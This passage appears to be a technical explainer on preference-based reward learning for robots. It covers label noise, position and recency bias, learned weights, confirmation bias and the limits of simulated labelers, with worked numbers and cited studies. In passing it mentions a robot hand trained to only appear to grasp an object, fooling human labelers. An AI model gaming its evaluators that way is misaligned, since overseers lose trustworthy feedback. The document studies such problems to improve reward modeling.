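Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label. If the model predicts a reward gap of 10 and the labeler clicks the wrong button, the penalty is about 10 under the ordinary formula but about 3 with the random-answer term, so a single mistake distorts the rewards less.

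The term also makes the fitted reward gaps larger. When 80% of labelers prefer one clip, the ordinary formula gives a gap of 1.39, while the new one gives 1.61 because it treats some of the other 20% as random clicks. The larger gap is an improvement if the mistakes are random. But in the warehouse example, where 80% preferred the robot that went on to crash, the term only widens the mistaken gap in that robot's favor. Random answers split evenly between the clips, so allowing for them can never change which clip gets the higher reward.

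A position term can correct a shared error. If $b$ is the advantage of being on the left,

$$P(\text{labeler picks left}) = \sigma(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}} + b)$$

Take the earlier example in which the true gap is 1.39 and $b$ is 1. Shuffling the sides alone gave a fitted gap of 1.13. With the position term, the model has to match people's choices both when the better clip is on the left and when it is on the right, which gives two equations:

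$$\Delta + b = 2.39 \qquad \Delta - b = 0.39$$

The solution is a gap of 1.39 and a position effect of 1, which are the true values.

If the better clip was always on the left, only the first equation remains. A gap of 2.39 with no position effect and a gap of 0 with a position effect of 2.39 both fit the labels perfectly. Collecting more labels this way can't show which is right.

A single value of $b$ can also miss left-right preferences that cancel out across labelers. Suppose half the labelers favor the left by 2 points and half favor the right by 2. The best shared value of $b$ is then 0, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.66. Giving each labeler a separate $b$ fixes this if every labeler has compared enough pairs.

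### Unequal weights on moments in a clip

The usual formula counts every moment in a clip equally. To allow for recency, a developer can multiply the reward of each step by a number that shrinks with its distance from the end:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, one robot arm sorts steadily and fumbles at the end, and the other works slowly and finishes well. If each second is one step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the steady arm still scores higher, 15.1 to 13.3. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the slow arm scores higher, 11.4 to 10.5. A developer who guesses $\gamma$ slightly wrong may therefore mispredict which arm the labeler will choose.

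Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, had a neural network learn the weights from the labels. For each moment it produces a reward $r_t$, based on everything in the clip so far, and a weight $w_t$, based on the whole clip. The weights in each clip add up to 1, and the network predicts choices from the weighted totals:

$$P(\text{labeler prefers segment 1}) = \sigma\left(\sum_t w^1_t r^1_t - \sum_t w^2_t r^2_t\right)$$

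The robot then trains on the rewards without the weights. If labelers overreact to a dramatic moment, the network can account for the overreaction in the weight and leave the reward unchanged, but it isn't guaranteed to. A reward of −2 with a weight of 0.5 contributes as much to the total as a reward of −10 with a weight of 0.1, so the labels alone may not be enough to separate the reward from the weight.

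Kim and colleagues labeled the clips themselves. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert, robots trained with their method averaged 49 in four maze tasks, compared with 20 for a standard reward model and 59 for the true reward. The weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn toward the goal or a fall onto the robot's back. The method also worked well on labels from a program that weighs all moments equally, so correcting for human attention can't be the only reason for its success.

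Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, repeated the comparison with labels from about 100 crowd workers. The table gives average scores for a standard reward model and for one with learned weights, using three training algorithms:

| Training algorithm | Walking and running | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 → 69.1 | 55.9 → 56.1 | 49.3 → 54.1 |
| CQL | 50.1 → 55.7 | 37.1 → 50.1 | 40.2 → 42.2 |
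| TD3BC | 51.9 → 71.8 | 23.8 → 25.4 | 1.8 → 5.6 |

The model with learned weights had the higher average in eight of nine comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny and each score comes from only three training runs. The large gain in the original four mazes disappeared. With IQL, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used, the standard model averaged 52 in those mazes and the model with learned weights averaged 51. The standard model's average had risen from 20, so the earlier gain may have depended on the number of labels, the people who gave them or the details of training.

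### When labels can't separate bias from reward

The position example shows a general problem: labelers' choices reveal only the sum of the reward gap and any bias they share. If 80% of them prefer the robot that later crashes, the sum is 1.39 in its favor. We would see the same labels if people liked crashes and judged them accurately, or if a crash were worth −3 and the way the clip ends added a bias of 4.39.

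Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for people who learn from experience. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds at a fixed but unknown rate. The user remembers the results and tends to pick options that have seemed to work. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

A user with a static bias misperceives results at fixed rates, whatever the user already believes. If the user perceives a fraction $u$ of successes and a fraction $v$ of failures as successes, an option with a true success rate of $\mu$ seems to succeed at the rate

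$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

In one of the paper's examples, $u$ is 0.75 and $v$ is 0.15, so options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to a biased user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the latter rates has the same experiences with the same probabilities. If both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, their choices also have the same probabilities at every step, so no method that uses only the choices can identify the biased user more reliably than a coin toss.

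The theorem covers severe biases too. With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, an option that succeeds 90% of the time seems to succeed 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70%. The user learns to prefer the worse option, and the observer still can't detect the bias.

Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. A user who is confident in an option perceives its failures as successes. The observer can test for this by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the biased user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of forced failures can distinguish biased and unbiased users with any desired reliability.

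In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely when the observer also forced the user to keep picking the option. When users could choose freely, separating them took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about 10 forced failures on average.

The same test can fail to detect static bias. If a user never mistakes a failure for a success ($v = 0$), forced failures look the same to the biased and the unbiased user, so their choices still match. If $v$ is above zero, forced failures affect the two users differently, but the paper doesn't work out how many an observer would need. Whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening is also an open question.

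This setting differs greatly from labeling clips, because the simulated users choose options for their own benefit and learn from the results, whereas a labeler judges someone else's behavior and usually gets no feedback. Biechy and colleagues didn't test people. They say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes and that even 16 forced failures would be too disruptive in real use. A labeling team has an advantage over the observer because it can check what really happened in some of the clips.

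### Why varied task designs help

Swapping the sides of the screen solves the position problem because it reverses the bias without changing the reward gap. Other changes to the task can also help, but we usually learn less from them. In the made-up pilot with delivery robots, the fitted reward for crashing was +1.39 with 2-second clips and −1.10 with 4-second clips. If people's view of crashes didn't change, lengthening the clips moved the bias by 2.49 points.

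That doesn't show how much bias remains in the 4-second clips. The true value of a crash could be −1.10 with no remaining bias, or −3 with a remaining bias of 1.90. The team can use a crash log to confirm that crashing is worse, but to measure how much worse, it needs a reference it trusts, such as labels from people who watched whole episodes. The belief model of Lang and colleagues similarly requires the developer to know what labelers thought had happened off screen.

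A team that might want to correct its labels later should vary the task from the start. It can randomly assign the side of the screen, the clip length and the wording, and store these with every label, along with an anonymous code for the labeler. The correction should apply only where the bias occurs. Penalizing the faster robot by 2.49 points in every pair, for example, would distort the labels for fast robots that drove safely.

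Software that looks for suspicious labels is a poor substitute. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the chance of a label with errors as

$$P' = P(1-N) + (1-P)N$$

where $P$ is the chance without errors and $N$ is the chance that an answer gets reversed. The 10% random-answer term is the case where $N$ is 5% for every pair. In the warehouse example, $N$ is 0 for ordinary pairs and 1 for pairs with a hidden crash, which turns an 80% preference for the safe robot into 20%.

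The researchers tested RIME, a method designed for errors that are equally likely in every pair. It keeps labels that the current reward model predicts well and reverses those to which the model assigns a very low probability. With 10% of labels wrong, a simulated four-legged robot achieved an average return of 575 when the errors were spread at random, but only 326 when they were concentrated in pairs whose clips were similar and hard for the reward model to predict.

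Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. With 30% of labels wrong, a two-legged robot scored 625 when the errors were tied to large differences in the force at its joints and 363 when they were random, perhaps because RIME could detect the pattern. But in the warehouse example, RIME could make things worse, because once the reward model has learned from the majority of labels to favor the crashing robot, the 20% that are correct look like errors.

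### Why tests with simulated labelers can mislead

Li and colleagues tested the corrections on labels from a program, as most researchers do. A program is fast and cheap, and its true reward is known. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made such programs less perfect by adding errors that people might make:

| Error | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Gives less weight to earlier steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
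| Random choice | Chooses by the logistic formula instead of always picking the higher return |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Skips a pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Ties | Calls a tie if the returns are close enough |

These errors help test whether an algorithm can cope with imperfect labels. Lee and colleagues found that mistakes and random choice often led to poor behavior. Researchers still use these errors. Kim and Choi (2026), for example, used them in *To Go Far, Go Together* when training simulated robots to suit different users.

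But the program's errors depend only on fixed settings and the true rewards, not on the labeling screen. The program would never have approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because it reads the reward from the simulator instead of judging camera footage. Swapping the clips or rewording the question wouldn't change its answers. A test with this program therefore can't show whether a new screen reduces bias, or whether a correction removes the bias that a real screen causes.

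Testing reward models with labels from a program instead of people can favor the wrong model. In the walking and running tasks that Yuan and colleagues trained with TD3BC, the standard reward model beat the one with learned weights by 74.8 to 63.3 when a program supplied the labels. When people supplied them, the model with learned weights won by 71.8 to 51.9. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* also found that the source of the labels matters, since one method did much worse with labels from a program than with labels from people.

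Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared labels from a program that made no errors with the majority vote of 50 people per pair. They trained a two-legged robot on three tasks and scored the results relative to training on the true reward.

| Task | Same answer in the first round | Score after the first round (people / program) | Score after the last round (people / program) |
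|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

People's labels worked better than the program's at first, possibly because people called ties when two clumsy movements seemed equally bad, while the program always picked a winner. By the end, the program's labels worked better. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the robot once its behavior was close to the goal. Meanwhile, the labelers had come to agree more often, so a team that tracked only agreement would have thought the labels were improving.

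People aren't always wrong when their labels differ from the program's. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports that human labels contradicted the task reward 60% of the time in one robot-hand dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random errors alone would produce at most about 50%. Unless the excess is due to chance, people were judging by something other than the task reward, or the task misled them in a consistent way. A difference of this kind helped in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues. They asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright, and the robot learned better from those labels than from the labels of a program that followed the true reward exactly.

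A team can make a simulated labeler more realistic by giving it error rates measured in a pilot. For the delivery robots, the simulated labeler would pick the right clip in 20% of crash pairs with 2-second clips and 75% with 4-second clips. Its accuracy would then depend on clip length, but only for the lengths and kinds of mistake that the pilot measured.
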